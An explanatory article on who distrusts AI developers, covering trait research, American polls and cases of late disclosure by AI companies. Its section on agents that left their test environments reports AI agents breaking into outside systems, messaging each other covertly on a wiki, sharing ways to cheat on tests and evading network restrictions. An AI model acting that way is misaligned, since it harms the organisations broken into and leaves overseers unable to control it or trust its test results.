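# Who distrusts AI developers and believes they hide dangers: psychological and political predictors

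## The beliefs and traits that these studies measure

Distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) developers is the expectation that the companies building AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, will not act competently or in the public interest. Some people also believe that these companies, or the governments that deal with them, hide dangers they know about. Psychologists and political scientists study whether these views are more common among people who see plots behind most public events, prize obedience, resent elites, or favor one side in party politics.

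Nearly all of this research has two problems. First, companies do sometimes withhold bad news, so a person who believes that AI developers hide dangers may just be well informed. Second, most researchers have measured related attitudes, such as general trust or fear of AI, instead of asking about concealment directly, so it is unclear how far their results apply to beliefs about concealment.

### Four outcomes

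People who discuss this subject often confuse four attitudes. Distrust is a judgement of the developers. Risk perception is how likely and how serious a person thinks the harms of AI are, whoever builds it. Concealment belief is the belief that AI developers know of dangers in their systems and hide them from the public. AI conspiracy belief is the belief that powerful people, or AI itself, secretly use AI to control or harm the public. The last two both involve a secret, but people can hide a danger without intending harm. For example, a company could hide a bad test result to protect a product launch without wanting to harm the public.

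Dana, an invented respondent who works as a hospital pharmacist, holds only one of the four attitudes, distrust. She scores high on it because she thinks AI companies would cut almost any corner to beat a rival. But she expects the harm to be minor, because hospitals and regulators will check any products that hospitals buy. She does not suspect concealment, because she thinks the companies describe their products' flaws in long documents that nobody reads and sell the products anyway. She also thinks the idea of a secret plan to control the population is silly.

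Now suppose Dana reads a well-sourced news story about a developer that withheld the results of a failed safety test. She forms a concealment belief on good grounds, without needing a conspiracy belief. She could also admire the engineers and still think the technology is likely to go badly wrong. Or she could believe that a government secretly uses AI against its own citizens without the developers' knowledge, which would be an AI conspiracy belief but not a concealment belief. The four are probably correlated to some degree in real samples, but researchers cannot tell them apart using a survey with one broad question about worry.

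Personality and politics may affect trust in AI developers because most people have little else to go on. When a company announces that its new model passed a safety test, almost nobody outside can check. Most people don't have the model, the test or the training to interpret the result, so they judge the people making the claim, using what they know of them and their general sense of how powerful organisations behave. A lasting disposition to trust or suspect such organisations can influence these judgments most when evidence is thin, and most of the public has little evidence about the inner workings of AI companies. This is a reason to study traits, but it doesn't establish how much they matter. If people mostly follow the news about particular companies, the correlations with traits should be small.

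### The traits

Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to explain events by the secret plots of powerful groups, whatever the particular theory. Some of the evidence for it is that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, even unrelated or contradictory ones. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) recounts that people who think Princess Diana faked her own death are also more likely to think that someone murdered her. Believers in a plot against John F. Kennedy are more likely to accept a plot behind the success of the Red Bull energy drink, a theory that psychologists made up for a study. The paper's own Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire asks respondents to rate the likelihood of five statements from 0 to 10. One is that "there are secret organizations that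 greatly influence political decisions". When 133 members of a German university answered it twice, about two weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, so the answers were fairly stable over that period. Other researchers use "conspiracy thinking" or "conspiracist ideation" to mean much the same thing.

Another of the five statements is that the public never learns of many very important events in the world. Online volunteers who took the English version gave it 8 out of 10 on average, so it is hardly a fringe opinion. The statement is close to a concealment belief that doesn't mention AI, so some of any correlation between this questionnaire and concealment belief will come from the similar wording. The wording overlaps even more in the longer scale that Brotherton, French and Pickering (2013), in *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories*, built from statements about unnamed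 governments and organisations. One of its statements is "New and advanced technology which would harm current industry is being suppressed". A high score does not show why a person agrees, and Bruder and colleagues object that in a country where this does happen, agreement may show sound scepticism. Such cases also occur in democracies. Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues (2023), in *The Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale-5*, name the Watergate affair as a conspiracy theory that was based on truth.

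Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) combines deference to authority, attachment to convention and hostility to those who break norms. The psychologist Altemeyer built the standard scale in 1981, and it later grew to 30 items. *Investigating Right Wing Authoritarianism With a Very Short Authoritarianism Scale* (Bizumic and Duckitt, 2018) uses six items, two for each part, including "What our country needs most is discipline, with everyone following our leaders in unity". RWA's effect on views of AI developers is hard to predict, because deference might lead a person to believe what an established company says, while attachment to convention might make the same person wary of what it sells.

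Many political scientists avoid the RWA scale because some of its items already contain conservative politics, which makes a correlation with political opinions partly circular. They prefer to measure an authoritarian predisposition, a lasting preference for order and sameness, which the political scientist Karen Stenner's theory links to perceived threat. The standard American version asks respondents which of two qualities matters more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance, and does not mention politics. Peterson and Swartz (2025) describe and test it in *Boys, girls, and children*. Scores on this measure and the RWA scale correlated at 0.64 in Bizumic and Duckitt's American sample of 395, and at 0.38 to 0.55 in earlier studies, so the two overlap but are not interchangeable. Small changes of wording also affect the child-rearing answers. In one of Peterson and Swartz's three experiments,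 replacing "child" with "girl" lowered the average score by 0.60 on a scale that runs to four.

Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a preference for hierarchy between social groups. The current scale, *SDO7 Scale* (Ho, Sidanius and colleagues, 2015), has 16 statements. Half concern open dominance ("Some groups of people must be kept in their place"), and half concern opposition to equality, a milder position that a person can hold without wanting anyone held down. Respondents who are comfortable with hierarchy may mind less that a few companies have great power, but this is an untested guess.

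People with populist attitudes see politics as a struggle between honest ordinary people and a corrupt elite. Jungkunz, Fahey and Hino (2021), in *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power*, divide this view into three elements: hostility to elites, the belief that the will of the people should decide, and a picture of politics as good against evil. On the usual definition a populist needs all three, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. A typical questionnaire item is "Most politicians do not care about the people", which covers only politicians. Using election surveys from 30 countries, Jungkunz and colleagues found that such scales predicted votes for populist parties in opposition but not for those in power. They explain that supporters of governing populists had turned their hostility toward other elites, such as journalists,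 experts and business leaders, whom the questionnaires did not cover. By the same logic, a respondent who thinks well of members of parliament and badly of technology executives would not count as a populist.

Institutional trust is confidence that a body such as a government or company will act competently and in the public interest. Survey researchers usually ask about one body at a time. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *The psychological and political correlates of conspiracy theory beliefs*, used the statement "The federal government in Washington can be trusted to do what is right". Trust in AI companies is not a useful predictor of distrust in AI developers, because the two are the same attitude scored in opposite directions. Trust in government is a separate attitude and could be linked to either more or less distrust of developers. People who trust the government may also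 trust AI companies, or they may distrust the companies and rely on the government to restrain them.

Personality questionnaires are the most general of these instruments. The Big Five traits are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to stress and worry). Respondents rate short self-descriptions such as "I am rather reserved, shy", where agreement lowers the extraversion score. The Dark Triad covers three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism, which is calculated manipulation; psychopathy, which combines impulsiveness with a lack of fear; and narcissism. A Machiavellianism item from the survey by Uscinski and colleagues is "I tend to manipulate others to get my way". It is often unclear what attitudes to AI these traits should predict. Before collecting data for *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager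 and colleagues (2024) predicted that manipulative people would dislike AI because it could expose what they are doing. They also saw a reason to expect the opposite, since such people might like AI because its amoral uses do not trouble them.

### Reading the results

Most findings in this field are correlations. To calculate one, a researcher converts each person's score on two measures to the number of standard deviations above or below that measure's average, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products across the sample. The result, r, ranges from -1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance that the two measures have in common.

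Uscinski and colleagues provide the best guide to how large these correlations are likely to be. In May 2021 they asked 2,021 American adults about 39 conspiracy theories and 15 traits, which yields 585 correlations. General conspiracy thinking had an average correlation of 0.44 with the specific beliefs, far higher than any other trait. Populism and support for political violence averaged around 0.25, conservative ideology and Republican identity under 0.10, and trust in government only -0.07. A correlation of 0.44 explains about 19 per cent of the variance, and one of 0.25 about 6 per cent. If both measures follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.25, about 58 of every 100 people in the upper half on populism will also be in the upper half on the belief, compared with 50 by chance. At 0.44 the figure is about 65.

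A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is ordinary in this research. It describes a tendency across a population and is a poor guide to any one person. A statistically significant correlation can be even weaker, since 0.05 passes the usual test with 2,000 respondents. The average correlation for party identity is small partly because it combines positive and negative correlations. Republicans were more willing to believe some theories and Democrats others, depending on whom the theory accused. Poor measurement also pulls correlations towards zero. Bizumic and Duckitt's six-item scale correlated at 0.37 on average with the attitudes that authoritarianism should predict, compared with 0.43 for an 18-item scale. Correcting both scales for imperfect reliability halved the gap. A weak result from a single survey question may therefore be due to the question itself.

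Traits also correlate with one another, so researchers usually use regression to estimate how strongly a belief is associated with one trait among people who are equal on the others, the "controls". For example, a belief might correlate at 0.25 with populism and at 0.44 with conspiracy mentality, while the two traits correlate at 0.45 with each other. With both traits in the regression, the coefficient for populism is (0.25 - 0.44 × 0.45) / (1 - 0.45²), or about 0.07, and the coefficient for conspiracy mentality is 0.41. Controlling for conspiracy mentality removes most of populism's association with the belief, even though the data are the same.

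Two studies can get different results for the same trait just because they controlled for different variables. Most of the traits in the American survey became weaker predictors when Uscinski and colleagues included all 15 in one model. In a German sample of 274, Bruder and colleagues regressed 33 specific conspiracy beliefs on conspiracy mentality and many other traits. Conspiracy mentality was the strongest predictor of every belief, with an average coefficient of 0.46. Right-wing authoritarianism still predicted 18 of the beliefs, though more weakly, while social dominance orientation and the Big Five personality traits mostly did not.

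Whether populism is irrelevant in the invented example depends on what causes what. Populist resentment may make people readier to see plots, and this readiness may lead them to the belief. This is mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. In that case, the total effect of 0.25 consists of an indirect effect through conspiracy mentality (0.45 × 0.41, about 0.18) and a direct effect of 0.07. But if conspiracy mentality comes first and produces both the populism and the belief, the numbers are the same and the 0.18 is not an effect of populism. A mediation analysis assumes the order of causes, and the fit of the figures cannot confirm it.

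Cross-sectional surveys, which question each person once, are especially prone to this problem. A respondent who distrusts AI companies and scores high on conspiracy mentality may have been suspicious since youth, or a recent run of scandals, in AI or elsewhere, may have raised both scores. Uscinski and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between such explanations, and call for experiments and for panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly. Researchers chose the child-rearing questions because the answers seem to shape political attitudes rather than result from them, but even this is disputed. Peterson and Swartz cite one study that found the answers are more an effect of political attitudes than a cause, and another that found evidence against this.

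## What opinion polls show about trust in AI companies

Most American adults distrust the people who run technology companies. In November 2026 only 33 per cent had confidence in them, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). Pollsters who ask specifically about AI companies get similar results. The polls described here are all American, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

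### How common the distrust is

The highest distrust figure is for the leaders of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 45 per cent of adults had no trust at all in these leaders and 29 per cent had "not so much", a total of 74 per cent. Only 3 per cent had a lot of trust. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

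Other pollsters found somewhat less distrust. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in American companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59 per cent had little or none. A quarter had "some" confidence and 8 per cent had more (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI*, 2026). CNN polled 2,480 adults in May, and 69 per cent trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users (WHIO, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). The advocacy group Demand Progress polled 2,257 likely voters online in November 2025, and 70 per cent distrusted the companies "to adequately prioritize safety" (*National AI Toplines*, 2025).

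The range from 59 to 74 per cent is not evidence of a rise over the year, because the pollsters asked about different people, offered different answer options and worked in different months. Pew, which repeated its question, got 59 per cent in both August 2024 and February 2026. However, Gallup's research with Bentley University reports a fall in trust that businesses will use AI responsibly, so the trend is unclear.

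In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm to society, as reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 per cent a bad thing. A researcher had just quit Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, but that news probably doesn't explain much of the general pessimism about AI. In March, 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53 per cent did. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change no larger than the poll's margin of error. Trust in company leaders may have changed more than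 these general views did.

Several of the autumn's polls measured risk perception, and the results varied widely with the wording. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about human extinction, only 33 per cent called it a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and a further 46 per cent saw a significant or moderate risk, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports. These results are compatible because many people are somewhat concerned about an outcome they think unlikely.

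Polls about the pace of AI development find similar majorities. In October, 64 per cent told the Associated Press-NORC Center that AI was developing "too fast", according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. People could hold all these views and still think well of the developers. However, Quinnipiac found more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33 per cent), which suggests that many people's fear is partly about who controls the technology.

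### Whether anyone has asked about hidden dangers

No national poll seems to include a direct question about whether AI companies know of dangers and hide them. A question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) comes fairly close. Interviewers asked 1,397 adults whether businesses were "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI", and 76 per cent said no.

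This is weak evidence that people believe AI companies hide dangers. The question covers every business that uses AI, so a customer who thinks a bank should disclose that a chatbot is answering the phone would also say no. It also doesn't mention danger, and a business can be less than transparent through carelessness. The questions on trust concern the right companies but leave out secrecy. The 74 per cent would therefore include Dana, the invented pharmacist who distrusts AI companies but doesn't suspect them of hiding anything.

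In the same March poll, Quinnipiac asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, and allowed people to answer that they didn't know enough to say. Forty-six per cent chose that answer, 47 per cent said the leaders did not represent their interests, and 5 per cent said they did. So some people who express distrust when a pollster offers only degrees of trust may have no firm opinion. The two questions also differ in other ways, so comparing their results can't establish how many people this applies to.

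### Age, sex, education and AI use

Quinnipiac published full tables for the March poll, which show who distrusts whom. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for any group within it, so small differences mean little.

Women fear AI more than men do, but men and women hold similar views of AI companies. Women were more likely to be very concerned about AI (44 per cent, against 32 per cent of men) and to expect it to do more harm than good in daily life (61 against 49). But 77 per cent of women and 76 per cent of men thought businesses were not transparent enough, and slightly more men than women said AI's leaders did not represent their interests. Using fear of AI to measure distrust of its developers would therefore overstate the difference between the sexes.

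People with a four-year college degree tend to distrust AI itself less than other people do, but distrust its makers more. Nineteen per cent of graduates said they could hardly ever trust information generated by AI, compared with 32 per cent of people without a degree. But 54 per cent of graduates said that AI's leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 43 per cent of non-graduates. This is one reason not to treat surveys about trust in "AI" as measures of trust in AI companies. YouGov (2026) found that 64 per cent of 1,099 adult citizens had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions, but these respondents were judging the technology rather than the companies that develop it.

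People who say they know more about AI are also more likely to say that its leaders don't represent them. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 64 per cent gave this answer, compared with 29 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Most of the difference comes from how many people answered "don't know enough", rather than from informed people turning against the industry. That answer was chosen by 27 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal and 69 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Among people who did take a side, about 88 per cent of the former and 97 per cent of the latter said the leaders did not represent them.

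The same calculation gives similar results for every other group in the table. Among people who gave a view, at least 87 per cent of every generation, both sexes, both education groups and supporters of both parties sided against the leaders. The groups differ much more in how many people had a view. Only 19 per cent of the oldest generation, born between 1928 and 1945, gave the distrustful answer, compared with 56 per cent of millennials, because three quarters of the oldest group did not feel able to judge.

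Age matters more for views of the technology. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over, even though younger people use it more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July and found that even among heavy users of AI, 63 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71 per cent of people who didn't use it.

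### Party

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) describes AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. Other polling gives this some support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences on whether AI needs safeguards negligible, although the institute campaigns for such safeguards. Demand Progress's pollsters asked likely voters which of two worries about regulating AI was greater, then asked the same about regulating business in general. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most 9 points on either worry about regulating AI, but by at least 34 points when asked about regulating business in general.

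Trust in the companies is another matter. In every comparison below except the first, Democrats gave the more distrustful or worried answer more often.

| Answer | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly | Pew, August 2024 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% | 60% |
| The same question | Pew, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 65% | 53% |
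| Distrust companies to prioritize safety | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 78% | 58% |
| Businesses not transparent enough about using AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 84% | 67% |
| AI's leaders do not represent my interests | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 54% | 35% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
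| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 63% | 47% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October 2026 (Boston 25 News) | about 75% | about 50% |

The Wisconsin description is about right on which view most people hold but wrong on how many hold it. Most Republicans distrusted the companies in both the Pew and the Demand Progress polls, but the Democratic majority was 12 points larger in the first and 20 points larger in the second. The gap between the parties also depends on the harm. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, which was a partisan subject long before AI.

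The party gap in trust is new. Pew found no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024. Its overall figure stayed at 59 per cent only because Republicans became less distrustful while Democrats became more so. Axios (2026) reports a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll of corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

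The most likely explanation is the change of president in January 2025. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI shifted in the same directions over the same period. The share of Republicans with little or no such confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 per cent. Republicans may have come to see the AI companies as allies of an administration they support. In the study by Jungkunz and colleagues, supporters of governing populists similarly stopped being hostile to politicians. The polls show only that the two changes happened together, so they can't confirm this explanation.

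The change is hard to explain by personality. Conspiracy mentality and authoritarian predisposition are thought to last for years, so they are unlikely to have changed enough to open a 12-point gap in 18 months. Some distrustful voters may have switched parties, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their mind about AI. Otherwise, people changed their view of the companies while their traits stayed much the same.

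### What a large majority leaves for traits to explain

A rare personality type cannot explain a level of distrust as high as the 74 per cent that Quinnipiac found. Suppose one adult in ten has a trait that makes them certain to distrust the leaders of AI companies. These people would account for 10 of the 74 percentage points. The other 64 would come from the remaining 90 per cent of adults, 71 per cent of whom would distrust the leaders. If the trait disappeared and the people who had it became like everyone else, the national figure would fall from 74 to 71 per cent.

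The trait would also look weak in a correlation. For two yes-or-no measures, r is the share of people who have both, minus the product of the two separate shares, divided by a term for how much each measure varies. Here that gives

r = (0.10 − 0.10 × 0.74) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.74 × 0.26) ≈ 0.20

and 0.20 is the highest value possible with these shares, since everyone with the trait already distrusts the leaders. A researcher could find a correlation of 0.20 and call the trait unimportant, although nobody who had it trusted an AI company.

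Personality traits could explain more of how strongly people distrust AI companies than of whether they distrust them. If everyone with this hypothetical trait were among the 45 per cent who have no trust at all, the trait's correlation with that answer would be 0.37. Studies that separate mild from complete distrust are therefore more likely to detect the influence of personality than studies that combine the two, as most headlines about these polls do.

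Something other than party may distinguish the people who are surest that AI will cause a catastrophe. In the Politico survey, 17 per cent of both Harris and Trump voters from 2024 thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, though Harris voters were more likely to choose the next answer down, a "significant" risk (26 per cent against 17). But Quinnipiac's March poll points the other way, with 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans "very concerned" about AI. Neither pollster published a measure of personality alongside these answers.

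The arithmetic applies only to rare traits, and conspiracy mentality may not be rare, since volunteers readily agreed with Bruder and colleagues' statement about events that the public never learns of. If most people share this suspicion, it could help explain why most people distrust AI companies. Correlations within one country would largely fail to show this, because they measure only differences between people.

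## What AI companies have disclosed late or withheld

AI companies have kept some safety problems from the public, but have also published a good deal of damaging information about themselves. The belief that a company hid a danger is correct only if the danger was real, the company knew of it, and it chose not to tell the public. People who argue over these cases mostly agree on what happened, but disagree about who knew and why those people kept quiet.

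### Secrecy before 2026

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to employees' shares, and the company released most former staff from the promise.

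The next month thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had substantial information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. The signatories did not name a specific hidden danger, so the letter is better evidence that companies could hide dangers than that any company was doing so.

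That July, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI discussion forum more than a year earlier. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reports that OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the forum held no customer data. OpenAI deliberately chose not to publish the incident, although it was a break-in at the company and did not concern a dangerous AI system.

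Some complaints about secrecy concern public documents. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it tests for severe risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer promising to safety-test models given extra training for a special purpose (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had failed to draw attention to the change, but anyone could read the new version, so this is a weaker charge than hiding it. Adler also said he was happy overall to see the update.

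### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 several companies admitted that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped environments meant to isolate them. The most serious case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day, according to its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

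One day is a short delay, but some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages or understand their significance. If so, the company negligently failed to put together what its staff knew, rather than concealing it. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, but two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's.

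OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Staff found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies admit only what others have already found. However, Anthropic had held the records since April and searched them only after a competitor's failure. It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the test instructions wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. A critic could dispute that description because, according to the same report, one model recognised that a target was real and carried on.

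The strongest evidence for the belief that AI developers hide dangers comes from OpenAI's handling of its agents' activity on a little-visited German wiki. From May, the agents used the site to share ways of cheating on their tests. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August. Reuters published the story on 4 September, citing two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks (carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*). OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later and said its disclosure practices "need to expand" (LBC, *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*). It later said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported (The Business Times,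 *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). That explanation makes sense only if officials knew about the activity and decided not to disclose it.

OpenAI's motive is less clear. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. OpenAI's defence that the industry lacks a reporting standard doesn't explain why it would refuse a direct question, but no US law required it to report the incident. The European Union does require reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases. The European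 Commission confirmed that it had received one about the wiki but would not say when.

On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such behaviour and six reports of earlier cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that under the rules, researchers report incidents to the company's senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The company therefore still controls much of what outsiders learn. Four days later, another agent got around its network restrictions, and this time OpenAI announced the problem itself and paused work on its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that Altman promised as much transparency as possible, except about weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had found in other companies' systems. Some of this secrecy protects the public, because criminals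 could use a published weakness before anyone repairs it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public, and through whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Early signs in late May; full connection on 20 July | 16 July, through Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, through OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Claude's break-ins at three organisations | From April 2026 | 23 and 24 July | 30 July, through Anthropic | Anthropic |
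| Agents' use of a German wiki | From May 2026 | Some weeks before September | 4 September, through outside researchers and Reuters | NDTV |
| File uploaded to cheat on a citation test | October 2025 | No date given | 16 September 2026, through OpenAI | The Indian Express |
| Evasion of network restrictions | 20 September 2026 | Within hours | During the pause that followed, through OpenAI | NDTV Profit |

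The Indian Express criticises Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI for reporting incidents months after they happened. Anthropic did publish months after the first of the three break-ins, but only six days after finding the last one. The delay before discovery is not evidence of concealment, because a company cannot conceal an incident it does not know about.

### Investigations, resignations and the companies' replies

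Regulators may be able to establish what the companies knew. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas also cover some marketing materials, and eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Neither a subpoena nor a lawsuit is a finding that a company hid anything.

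The European Commission learned of the July incidents before the public did. Its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them privately, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission asked for more details, and in early December it was still assessing the answers. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

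Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction, also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his job and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. These are mainly accusations of recklessness, which need not involve concealment, so they support distrust more than they support the belief that companies hide dangers. Robinson's criticism is still relevant to how far readers should rely on OpenAI's safety reports, because he led the writing of them.

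The companies' best reply is that they publish many of their own problems. In July OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model that kept trying to get around its restrictions, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the company's safeguards at length. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, requires a safety review before each new stage of use, and has held back a model that needed more work. It also admits that it can't yet fully rely on a model's training to prevent harm, which a company trying to convince the public that its products were safe would probably have left out. However, the reviewers OpenAI names for these decisions are an internal advisory group and a committee of its own foundation's board.

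Published rules also let outsiders check what companies have promised and whether they are keeping their promises. Twelve companies have issued safety frameworks since an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 criteria to see what each company had committed to. OpenAI's framework includes a promise to "halt further development" if a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk before adequate safeguards exist. After the Hugging Face breach, safety experts argued that OpenAI might already have passed this published threshold, Fortune (2026) reported.

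### Documented, open and unsupported claims

Documented evidence supports the claim that OpenAI knew about the wiki and didn't tell the public. Outside researchers found the edits, people with inside knowledge said the company had kept quiet, and OpenAI gave a reason for doing so.

Experts have grounds for asking whether OpenAI had crossed its own "Critical" threshold, but the answer depends on test results and on how one reads the framework. Unnamed insiders say that lawyers discouraged the wiki investigation, which OpenAI denies. Both questions are open, though internal documents could settle either.

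The claim that a company has built a sentient AI and is hiding it from the public is unsupported. The closest thing to evidence is the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In the conversations he published, LaMDA talked fluently about feelings, but a program trained on human writing would do that whether or not it had any. Google rejected his conclusion. A company also couldn't know that it had a sentient AI to hide, because scientists have no agreed test for sentience in AI.

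Claims can move between these groups. In early August 2026, a person who said that OpenAI was hiding another incident would have had little evidence, but by mid-September the claim was largely documented. A researcher who marks such a belief as mistaken therefore needs to check what the public could have known on the day of the survey.

### Whether conspiracy theories are suspect as a class

Philosophers disagree about how much doubt a conspiracy theory deserves before anyone has examined it. Generalists think conspiracy theories are suspect as a class, so a person may reasonably doubt a new one from the start. Particularists think people should judge each theory on its own evidence, like any other claim.

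Brian Keeley made an influential argument for being suspicious of conspiracy theories in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999). When the expected evidence fails to appear, believers have to explain why, often by adding journalists, courts and investigators to the plot. Eventually they must distrust almost every source they could learn from. Charles Pigden, a particularist, replies that history is full of real conspiracies, so anyone who refused to believe in conspiracies would have to reject much of what historians know.

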